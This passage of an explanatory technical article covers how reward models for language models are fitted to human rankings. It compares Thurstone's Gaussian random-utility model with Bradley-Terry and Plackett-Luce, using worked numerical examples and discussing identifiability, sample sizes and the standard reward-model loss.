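# Learning reward models from human rankings under Gaussian random utility, and the relation to Bradley-Terry

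## Ranking outputs and inferring hidden utilities

Language models learn part of their behaviour from human judgments of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score that fits those comparisons. The statistics behind the scores date to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person comparing two handwriting samples has a hidden, fluctuating impression of how good each one is, and picks the one that seems better at that moment. Thurstone assumed the fluctuations were Gaussian. Most reward models instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) writes with noise from the skewed Gumbel distribution.

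### Why people rank

Suppose a model has written three answers to a question about how to descale a kettle. Answer A gives the steps in four lines. Answer B gives the same steps over a page, with reasons and warnings. Answer C leaves out the rinsing. A rater puts A first, B second and C last. This three-way ranking contains three pairwise results: A over B, A over C, and B over C. If the rater had named only a favourite, the developers would have best-of-three data and would not know how B and C compare.

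A ranking stays the same whichever numbers a rater would have used to score the outputs. If the developers asked for marks out of ten instead, one rater's 7 might be another's 5, and the same rater might mark more harshly after a run of good answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings often kept as side information. Some forms that look like ratings are comparisons, in which the rater marks on a five-point scale how much better one response is than the other. Developers often reduce this mark to a win or loss before training.

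*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that comparing outputs works better than scoring them. In the study, 51 lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write outputs at three quality levels for each task. Each lawyer scored three outputs against an expert rubric on some tasks and compared three outputs in pairs on others. When comparing, the lawyers preferred the higher-level output in 66.9% of pairs. Rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

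Length confounds this result, because the better outputs were also longer. When the team regenerated the weaker output in each pair to reverse which was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference was associated with length. The comparisons were also tested against a detailed rubric, whose criteria may not have matched the qualities that the instructions varied. A single overall score might have done better or worse than the rubric.

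Ranking also has a drawback, because a rater who puts A above B has not indicated whether A is slightly better or far better. Inferring how far apart the outputs are requires a model of how the rater arrives at a ranking.

### Utility, noise and likelihood

A latent utility is the unobserved number that a rater is assumed to attach to an output when judging it. If these numbers never changed, the rater would give the same order every time. People do not behave like this, and a random utility model allows for it by adding noise:

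$$U_A = \mu_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad U_B = \mu_B + \varepsilon_B, \qquad U_C = \mu_C + \varepsilon_C.$$

Each $\mu$ is the mean utility of an answer, and each $\varepsilon$ is random noise that takes a new value at every judgment. The rater reports the order of the three $U$s. Suppose the means for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and in one judgment the noise is −0.3 for A, +0.9 for B and +0.2 for C. The utilities are then 1.7, 1.9 and 0.2, so the rater reports B, A, C, although A has the highest mean. With best-of-three data, the rater would report only B.

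For a single pair, A wins when $\mu_A - \mu_B$ is larger than $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$. If the noise for every answer comes independently from the same distribution, the chance of this depends on nothing but the difference in means:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

The link function $F$ turns a utility difference into a preference probability. It equals one half when the difference is zero and approaches 1 as the difference grows. Gaussian and Gumbel noise give different link functions.

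Noise in a rater's choices makes it possible to measure the distance between utilities. A perfectly consistent rater would choose A over B every time, whether the gap between them were small or large. When a rater is inconsistent, choosing A 55% of the time suggests that the two are close, and 95% suggests that they are far apart. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, lists this as the main assumption of choice modelling: relative utility is a function of how often a person picks one item over the other in repeated choices.

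Statisticians infer utilities from choices using the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with a given set of utilities assigns to the judgments people made. Say a rater compares A and B ten times and picks A eight times. If $p$ is the chance of picking A, the likelihood of that sequence of choices is $p^8(1-p)^2$. This is about 0.001 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0043 at $p = 0.9$, and it reaches its maximum of about 0.0067 at $p = 0.8$. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the utilities that maximize the likelihood, so the estimated utility gap between A and B is the difference that $F$ maps to 0.8. Reward models apply the same method at scale. The network outputs the mean utilities, and training adjusts its weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

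The fitted reward model scores responses that nobody has ranked, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate responses, either to return as the output or to use as examples for further training. Lambert calls the second use rejection sampling.

### Where the noise comes from

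The term $\varepsilon$ covers everything that makes judgments vary while the answers stay the same. That takes in at least three different things.

One source of randomness in rankings is that the same person may judge the same pair differently on different occasions, which was Thurstone's starting point. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this for responses from language models. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks a given side with probability 0.8, independently each time, would match their own earlier choice in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. Real pairs are not all alike, though. Consistency was lower where the participant had first answered "slightly better" than where the answer was "much better", as one would expect if small utility gaps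 produce more wavering.

People also disagree with each other. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge the same 120 answer pairs and excluded the one who agreed least with the rest. The other five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was about whether there was any difference worth reporting. In 63% of the cases where two people judged a pair differently, one called it a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Each person judged each pair only once, so some of the apparent disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

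The basic model does not allow ties, and Thurstone's law likewise assumes that observers may not answer "equal". *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives a separate model for people who cannot tell close options apart.

The data also omit features of the situation. The same person may want answer A when standing in the kitchen with a phone, and answer B when sitting at a desk, worried about an expensive coffee machine. Lambert points to how the interface displays the choices, and to preferences that shift as a labeller works through a long series of examples that training treats as independent. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of empirical research on choice, argues that unobserved differences between people are only one component of the random part of utility. It also finds that the variance is unlikely to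 be constant between people, within one person, or across times and places.

Benavoli introduces the noise as a departure from rationality. Koyejo calls it "unobserved individual factors", and on that reading the rater may not be making a mistake. Both descriptions lead to the same formulas, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer values from a fitted utility.

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a short answer, A, with a long answer, B, once, and 700 choose A. Every rater might have a 70% chance of choosing A. Or 700 raters might always choose the short answer and 300 the long one. Or every rater might choose the short answer on a phone and the long one at a desk, and 700 could have been on a phone. The likelihood is $p^{700}(1-p)^{300}$ in all three cases, so the fitted utility gap between A and B is the same.

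A developer should respond differently in each case. If everyone leans towards A, giving everyone A is reasonable, and the gap measures how clear the preference is. If there are two camps, the gap measures the size of the majority, and a model that always produces A gives 300 people the answer they like less. If the preference depends on the device, the developer should record the device so that the model can give everyone the answer they prefer.

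Thurstone saw part of this, and would extend the law from one observer to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by its members' biases about features of what they were judging. Preferences about long, blunt or political answers may well split a group in this way. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own utility function and then adds noise to each choice. The standard procedure it describes still fits one reward function to everyone's pooled preferences.

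Separating the sources requires having the same person judge the same pair again, having many people judge the same item, or recording the circumstances. A single pass over many pairs does not supply this data. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each response, along with pairwise preferences, to study how preferences vary when several responses may be equally valid. Careful designs can still mix the sources. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed each pair in both orders but gave the two orders to different annotators, so that no one could rely on memory of an earlier judgment. It interprets the high inconsistency rates as a sign that even qualified people struggle to hold stable preferences between complex, high-quality answers. But under this design, the rates also include disagreement between annotators and any effect of the order.

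### Identifiability and sample complexity

Adding 5 to each of the mean utilities 2, 1 and 0 makes them 7, 6 and 5. In the example above, the utilities change from 1.7, 1.9 and 0.2 to 6.7, 6.9 and 5.2, and the rater still reports B, A, C. The shift doesn't change the ranking for any other draw of the noise either, so every possible ranking keeps the same probability. Every possible dataset therefore has the same likelihood under both sets of means.

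A quantity is identifiable if the probabilities of the observable choices determine it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The differences between utilities can be identified from choices, but their level cannot, and even the differences are identifiable only once the modeller has fixed the distribution of the noise. This is necessary because doubling every mean and every noise term leaves all orders unchanged, so choices do not determine the unit of measurement either. Thurstone set the zero point and the unit by convention, using one specimen's value as zero and the spread of its impressions as the unit.

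When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the constant can be different for every prompt. A developer can still use the scores to pick the best of A, B and C, since the constant shifts all three equally, but the scores are not absolute. A score of 3 for a kettle answer and 1 for a tax answer does not show that the kettle answer is better, because no rater compared the two. A high score also does not show that an answer is good because, as Lambert notes, every response in a comparison can be wrong and the rater will still choose one.

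More data reduces sampling error, but it does not help identify the level of the two utilities. Suppose the true chance of choosing A over B is 0.7. The observed share will typically miss by about 4.6 percentage points after 100 independent comparisons, and by about half a point after 10,000. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Here, it takes roughly 320 comparisons to get within 5 points of the true share with 95% probability, and roughly 8,100 to get within 1 point. The 68.0% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, even if we treat its 75 comparisons as independent.

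The number of observations needed depends on how accuracy is measured. If the true chance that a rater prefers A to B is 0.51, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons, yet ranking the two in the wrong order would hardly matter. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) accounts for this by penalising a misranked pair according to the gap between the two utilities, so swapping near-equals adds little to the penalty. The paper treats full rankings and winner-only reports as separate kinds of feedback. For the same number of judgments, full rankings give more information, because a rater who orders A, B and C also compares B with C instead of only naming A as the winner.

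## Thurstone's Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model on the same comparisons

Thurstone's Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model use different link functions but predict almost the same choices for most pairs. They differ on pairs where one output is strongly favoured over the other, on mislabelled pairs, and on rankings of three or more outputs.

### Thurstone's formula and its cases

Suppose a rater's utilities for items $i$ and $j$ are jointly normal, with means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, and a correlation $\rho_{ij}$ within a single judgment. The rater prefers $i$ when $U_i - U_j$ is positive. A difference between jointly normal variables is itself normal, and this one has mean $\mu_i - \mu_j$ and variance

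$$s_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

Dividing the difference by $s_{ij}$ puts its random part on the standard normal scale, so

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Thurstone solved the same equation for the distance. If a rater chooses $i$ 76% of the time, the two means lie about $0.71\,s_{ij}$ apart, because $\Phi(0.71)$ is about 0.76.

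The equation has too many unknowns to solve. Each pair of items adds one observed proportion and one unknown correlation, which leaves no data for estimating the means and standard deviations. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. Case I assumes that every pair has the same correlation. Setting one item's mean to zero and its standard deviation to one then leaves $2n-1$ unknowns for $n$ items. Thurstone concluded that at least five items were necessary, since five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns. Case II applies the equation to a group of observers.

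Case III sets the correlation to zero, so that $s_{ij} = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$. This is the unequal-variance Thurstone model. Case IV approximates it with a linear equation, for standard deviations that do not differ much. Case V makes all the standard deviations equal, and if they are all 1 the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

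Thurstone recommended this equal-variance model, Case V, only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be the most useful, but Case V became the standard version.

*Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which Case V gets the spacing of specimens wrong. The standard deviation of observers' impressions grows by half from specimen A to B, and by half again from B to C. B's mean is one of A's standard deviations above A's mean, and C's mean is one of B's standard deviations above B's, so the distance from B to C is 50% longer than the distance from A to B. Yet observers prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, because the extra noise exactly offsets the extra distance. A Case V fit to these proportions would space the three specimens evenly.

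The assumption of zero correlation matters less. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that Case V works in the same way if every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, because the variance of the difference is then $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ for all pairs, and a common variance only changes the unit of measurement. Thurstone had noted that such correlation can arise when an observer in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting samples. If the mood adds the same amount to every utility, it cancels out of every comparison. Mosteller found it hard to imagine uncorrelated attitude items, but easy to imagine nearly equal correlations such as 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42.

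Equal standard deviations are a stronger requirement, though Mosteller showed in a sequel that if only one item's standard deviation differs from the rest, a Case V fit misplaces that item but spaces the others correctly. Böckenholt calls the distinctions between the Cases misleading in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* (2006), because different sets of variances and correlations can produce identical choices. Pairwise data alone cannot resolve the harder problem of correlations that differ from pair to pair.

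### Bradley-Terry from Gumbel noise

Thurstone chose the normal distribution partly because it fitted the data well, and suggested that others try different shapes, such as a triangular distribution. A Gumbel variable $\varepsilon$ falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Its density has a longer tail on the right.

Let $U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$, with independent Gumbel noise for each item. The derivation is easier with $Y_i = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$, which exceeds $y$ with probability $e^{-y}$. That makes $Y_i$ an exponential variable, the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at every moment. Writing $v_i = e^{u_i}$ gives $U_i = \log(v_i / Y_i)$, so $U_i$ is larger than $U_j$ exactly when $Y_i/v_i$ is smaller than $Y_j/v_j$. These are again exponential waiting times, now with rates $v_i$ and $v_j$, and the item with the shorter wait wins. To find the chance that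 $i$ wins, multiply the density of its wait ending at time $t$ by the chance that $j$'s wait is longer, and integrate:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i t}\, e^{-v_j t}\, dt = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility difference, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The Bradley-Terry formula predates its derivation from Gumbel noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 gave each competitor a playing strength $v$ and made winning probabilities proportional to strength. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Eric Holman and Anthony Marley with discovering that Gumbel noise leads to the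 same probabilities. Yellott notes that Thurstone was unlikely to have thought of using the Gumbel distribution, since it became prominent in statistics only in 1928.

### One step, then several

Suppose neighbouring items in a ranking differ in utility by 1, and each item has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Thurstone's model gives the better of two neighbours a $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 76.0\%$ chance of winning. Bradley-Terry gives the same probability if neighbours differ by $\log(0.760/0.240) = 1.154$. One Thurstone unit therefore corresponds to about 1.154 Bradley-Terry units at this gap, and utilities from the two models must be converted before they can be compared.

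When both models are matched to give a 76.0% probability for neighbouring items, their predictions differ slightly for items two steps apart. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so odds of 3.17 to 1 between neighbours become $3.17^2$, about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91.0%. Under Thurstone's model the normal deviates add, so the deviate for neighbours doubles from 0.707 to 1.414, and $\Phi(1.414)$ is 92.1%.

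| Steps apart | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry | Upsets, Thurstone | Upsets, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 64.0% | 1 in 2.8 | 1 in 2.8 |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 1 in 4.2 | 1 in 4.2 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 91.0% | 1 in 13 | 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 1 in 59 | 1 in 33 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 1 in 428 | 1 in 102 |

At four steps, the two models' probabilities of the expected result still differ by less than one percentage point, but Bradley-Terry predicts about four times as many upsets as Thurstone's model. The models are hard to tell apart from data. Even if the 76.0% were known exactly, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,500 comparisons of a pair two steps apart, or about 1,000 of a pair four steps apart.

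Empirical work has mostly found the two models interchangeable on pairwise comparisons. Yellott reports that Thurstone's Case V, Bradley-Terry and a third model fitted a large body of pairwise data published by Dawkins in 1969 about equally well. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, call it folklore that different pairwise models predict about equally well. This is good evidence for pairs that people often disagree about, but little evidence for pairs so lopsided that the less preferred item wins only a handful of times in a dataset.

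### How each model treats a surprising result

Maximum likelihood estimation minimizes a sum of losses, one for each comparison. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. Let $d$ be the winner's utility minus the loser's, in steps. With the two models matched as above, the losses are

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\left(1 + e^{-1.154\,d}\right).$$

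When $d$ is negative, the rater chose the item with the lower fitted utility. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) compares these losses for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. For badly misordered pairs, the Gaussian loss grows with the square of the margin, while the logistic loss grows in proportion to it. In the matched example, when the chosen item is four steps below the other, the loss is 6.1 under the Gaussian model and 4.6 under Bradley-Terry. At eight steps, the losses are 18.7 and 9.2.

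The slope of the loss determines how strongly a comparison moves the fitted utilities. For an upset at four steps, the slope is 2.2 under the Gaussian model and 1.14 under Bradley-Terry. At eight steps the Gaussian slope is 4.1, but the Bradley-Terry slope cannot exceed 1.154, however unlikely the recorded choice. Kruzhilov also finds the Gaussian loss 1.6 times steeper for a pair with equal utilities, but this difference comes almost entirely from the units. With the units matched, the slopes are 0.56 for the Gaussian model and 0.58 for Bradley-Terry.

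If the noise is Gaussian, the extra weight is right, since a large upset is then very strong evidence that the fitted utilities are wrong. But an upset may also come from a rater who pressed the wrong button, and such mistakes distort the Gaussian fit somewhat more than the Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose raters make this mistake 1% of the time on a pair whose true gap is four steps. With unlimited data, a Gaussian fit to Gaussian choices would estimate the gap as 3.2 steps, and a Bradley-Terry fit to Bradley-Terry choices would estimate it as 3.4.

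Both losses are convex in the utilities when the noise variances are fixed, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A finite minimum may still not exist. If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons and neither is compared with any other item, widening the gap between their utilities always makes the data more probable, so the estimated gap grows without bound. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for a finite minimum, which Lester Ford proved for Bradley-Terry in 1957. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. The same condition applies to the equal-variance Thurstone model. When it holds, the solution is unique once one utility or the average utility is set to zero.

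When the condition fails or nearly fails, one old workaround, described by Mosteller, is to exclude pairs whose normal deviate is beyond about 2, meaning that one item won more than about 98% of the time. Modern fits more often add a penalty on large utilities or a prior distribution, which keeps the estimates finite for any set of outcomes. If each response appears in only one comparison, as is common in preference data for language models, separate utilities for the responses have no finite estimates without a penalty or prior. A reward model can still learn from such data because it computes every score with the same network.

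### What the wrong link costs

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and a developer fits Bradley-Terry anyway. If every pair meets equally often, the order of the items comes out right. Let $m$ be the number of comparisons per pair and $W_i$ the total wins of item $i$. At the maximum of the Bradley-Terry likelihood, each item's fitted number of wins equals its actual number:

$$W_i = m \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat u_i - \hat u_j)}}.$$

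An item with a higher fitted utility has a better chance against every opponent, so its sum on the right is larger. The fitted utilities therefore rank the items in order of total wins.

If each pair is compared $m$ times and the noise is independent and identically distributed, item $i$ wins $m \sum_{j \neq i} F(u_i - u_j)$ comparisons on average. When the link function $F$ is strictly increasing, ranking items by expected wins is equivalent to ranking them by true utility, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their wins, so with enough data it recovers the true order even though its formula is wrong, but the distances between its estimated utilities can still be wrong. The Gaussian fit does not always rank items by wins in a finite dataset, because it gives surprising results more weight.

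The argument can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose four items have unit-variance Gaussian noise and true utilities of 0 for C, 1.6 for M, 3 for A and 3.2 for B. The developers compare only A with C, B with M, and M with C. With unlimited data, A beats C 98.3% of the time, while B beats M and M beats C 87.1% of the time each. Bradley-Terry can match all three figures exactly by placing A 4.06 above C, M 1.91 above C, and B 1.91 above M. This puts B only 3.82 above C, so the model wrongly ranks A above B, and the developers can't detect the error from the fit because it matches the data exactly.

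This happens because, as the table above shows, Bradley-Terry needs a longer distance than Thurstone's model to produce a probability as extreme as 98.3%. The fit therefore stretches the single long comparison between A and C more than the two shorter ones that lead to B. More comparisons of the same pairs cannot correct this, but comparing A directly with B would help. Uneven designs are normal in practice because, as Fang and colleagues note, comparing every pair becomes too expensive when there are many items.

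Ranking items by their number of wins can mislead when the comparison design is uneven, because an item can win often by facing weak opponents. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that when some pairs are never compared, ranking items by win rate can give a different order from the Bradley-Terry ranking, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

Even with an equal design, Bradley-Terry can rank items in a different order from their means when the items differ in noise. Suppose most opponents have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An item with mean 1 and standard deviation 3 beats such an opponent 62.9% of the time, while an item with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5 beats it 87.1% of the time. The second item wins more comparisons and gets the higher Bradley-Terry utility, despite its lower mean.

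Neither the Gaussian nor the logistic link can fit cyclic majority preferences. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of utilities reproduces the majorities, because $F(u_i - u_j)$ exceeds one half only when $u_i$ is larger than $u_j$. Fang and colleagues describe this as a limit on every model that depends only on utility differences. Such a model has $n-1$ free parameters to fit the $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities among $n$ items.

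### From pairs to full rankings

With Gumbel noise, the waiting-time argument extends directly to rankings. The item whose wait ends first takes first place, and it is item $i$ with probability $v_i$ divided by the sum of all the $v$s. Exponential waits have no memory, so the remaining items then start afresh. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is

$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B + v_C} \times \frac{v_B}{v_B + v_C}.$$

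This is the Plackett-Luce model. A ranking of ten items is a product of nine such fractions, which a computer evaluates almost instantly.

Under the Gaussian model, the rater reports the ranking A, B, C when $U_A - U_B$ and $U_B - U_C$ are both positive. The two differences are jointly normal and share $U_B$, so the probability of the ranking is not the product of their separate probabilities. Böckenholt writes the probability of a ranking of $J$ items as an integral over a normal distribution in $J-1$ dimensions. With ten items, training would need the value of a nine-dimensional integral for every ranking at every step. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2018), in *Leading the Field*, note that such integrals usually have no simple closed form, although many papers approximate them numerically. The computation is easier when the rater reports only the top item, since Vojnović and Yun give the probability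 that an item comes top as a one-dimensional integral for any number of items, provided the noise is independent.

It takes less computation to split each ranking into its pairwise results and treat them as independent, which statisticians call rank breaking. The Gaussian model then needs only $\Phi$. But the three results from a three-way ranking come from the same three utilities, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

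For three items one step apart, with A best and C worst, the matched Plackett-Luce model gives nearly the same results as the Gaussian model, which takes more compute. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 53.7% under Plackett-Luce and 53.6% under the Gaussian model. The probability that A ranks first differs more, at 70.7% under Plackett-Luce and 72.9% under the Gaussian model.

Unequal variances have a larger effect on which item ranks first. Suppose three items have the same mean, but the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the others have 1. Each pairwise comparison is then 50-50. With independent Gaussian noise, the first item ranks first 42.8% of the time and each of the others 28.6%, by the formula in Evans and colleagues. The first item also ranks last 42.8% of the time, but best-of-three data record only the winner. A developer who fits an equal-variance model to the winners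 would conclude that raters like the first item best.

### Ranking from the bottom up

A ranking interface can ask for the best output first or the worst output first, and it would be odd if this choice alone changed how often a given order appeared. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, shows that every model with independent, identically distributed and symmetric noise, including the Gaussian model, has this reversal symmetry. Negating all the utilities leaves the shape of the noise distribution unchanged.

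Plackett-Luce lacks this symmetry unless all items are equally good. Suppose raters build the ranking from the bottom by choosing the worst remaining item each time, again with Plackett-Luce probabilities, and that both directions give the same probabilities for every pair. For the three items above, the order A, C, B then has a probability of 16.9% from the top down and 20.3% from the bottom up. The Gaussian model gives 19.3% in both directions. The Plackett-Luce probabilities differ because the model's Gumbel noise is asymmetric.

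The gap for three items is at most 5 percentage points, and Yellott thought it would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment. But about 2,100 rankings in each direction would be enough to detect the difference between 16.9% and 20.3%, with the same error rates as before. A small violation is also a weak reason to prefer the Gaussian integral, given how much computation it takes.

### Adding another option

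Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of choosing A rather than B as the favourite are $v_A/v_B$, whatever other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed it as an axiom of choice in 1959. It lets developers combine data from sets of different sizes without changing the utilities.

The standard objection to Plackett-Luce is the red bus and blue bus example. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. A commuter who does not care about colour should still take the car half the time and split the other half between the buses. But Plackett-Luce has to keep the odds of car to red bus at 1 to 1, and the blue bus is as attractive as the red one, so each option gets a third and the car's share falls from a half to a third. The same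 problem arises when a rater sees one concise answer and two near-copies of a long one.

Switching to Gaussian noise alone does not solve this. If all three options have equal means and independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, each is still chosen a third of the time by symmetry. The problem comes from assuming that a commuter's liking for the red bus varies independently of their liking for the blue one. If the buses share their noise completely, the car is still chosen half the time, and a Gaussian model can represent this by correlating the buses' noise. The Gaussian model with independent, equal-variance noise violates the axiom only slightly. In the example with A, B and C, the odds of A over B as the favourite are 3.17 to 1 when only those two are available and 3.25 to 1 when C is also available.

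Yellott's 1977 paper gives a reason one might still want the axiom. If someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then between ten identical cups of each, the chance of ending up with coffee should presumably be the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The highest of ten Gumbel utilities is again Gumbel, shifted by $\log 10$ for every drink. With Gaussian noise, the highest of many utilities varies less than a single one, so extra cups of every drink raise the share of the best-liked drink. The example assumes that a person's liking for identical cups varies independently from cup to cup, the same assumption that caused the trouble with the buses.

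The same paper examines whether choices can reveal the shape of the noise. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit to pairs would not show that the noise is Gumbel, because some other distributions, which Yellott finds unappealing, also give logistic differences between independent draws. Once the data include choices from three items as well as from pairs, Gumbel is the only independent, identically distributed noise that satisfies Luce's axiom. Yellott also conjectured that such data would distinguish any two types of noise, but later gave a counterexample, which does not affect the result for Gumbel noise.

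In the running example, the two models differ on rankings that have A on top. Under Plackett-Luce, A coming first carries no information about the order of B and C, so B beats C in 76.0% of these rankings. Under the Gaussian model the figure falls to 73.6%, because A is more likely to come first when B, its closest rival, has drawn a low utility. Detecting that difference would take about 3,300 rankings of the same three items.

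## The standard reward model for language models

A reward model can apply the Bradley-Terry formula even to responses that raters compared only once, because one network computes every score.

### The loss and its Gaussian version

The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state after the last token into a single score $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Each training example has a prompt, the response the rater chose, $y_c$, and the one the rater rejected, $y_r$. Training minimises the average of

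$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 behind. In PyTorch, a common programming library, a developer can switch to Gaussian noise by changing one line:

```
loss = -logsigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected).mean()   # Bradley-Terry
loss = -log_ndtr(r_chosen - r_rejected).mean()     # Gaussian
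```

The function `log_ndtr` is the logarithm of $\Phi$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives both versions from disagreement between people. It assumes that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true utility of each response and then chooses without further randomness. If the difference between two biases has a logistic distribution, the result is Bradley-Terry, and if it has a standard Gaussian distribution, the result is $\Phi(r_c - r_r)$. The $\sqrt{2}$ of Case V does not appear because the difference itself has a standard deviation of 1.

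The logistic loss entered this field in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward to people's pairwise choices and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy (the model or agent that produces the behaviour). Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, call this the traditional approach for language models. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, with rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, which yield 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, and that the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset separately. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses. Starling's developers, who also built an early model, instead used the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking.

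The Bradley-Terry loss is still the usual choice. Lambert's textbook (November 2026 version) describes it as the most common kind of reward model, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the de facto standard for learning utilities from pairwise preferences. But preference training is now only one stage among several. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can often reward a model for verifiably correct answers. Some also prompt a language model to judge answers, although Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. None of these sources measures how often the leading companies use the Bradley-Terry loss.

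### The constant for each prompt

The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt alone, $f(x)$, to the reward leaves the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats all rewards that differ in this way as one equivalence class and proves that they also lead to the same optimal policy, since adding $f(x)$ changes every policy's expected reward on a prompt by the same amount.

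The constant does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. If a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top-scoring tenth for further training, prompts that happened to receive a high constant will supply too many of the examples. Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt avoids this.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would link the constants. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons, and in their simulations these produced better reward models. The benefit was largest when the responses to a given prompt were of similar quality. Their explanation is that responses to different prompts differ more in utility on average, so annotators mislabel fewer comparisons. However, the annotator in these simulations was a reward model. If its developers trained it in the usual way, its scores also contain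 an arbitrary constant for each prompt. People might also struggle to compare an answer about kettles with an answer about tax.

### The unit, and what it does to policy training

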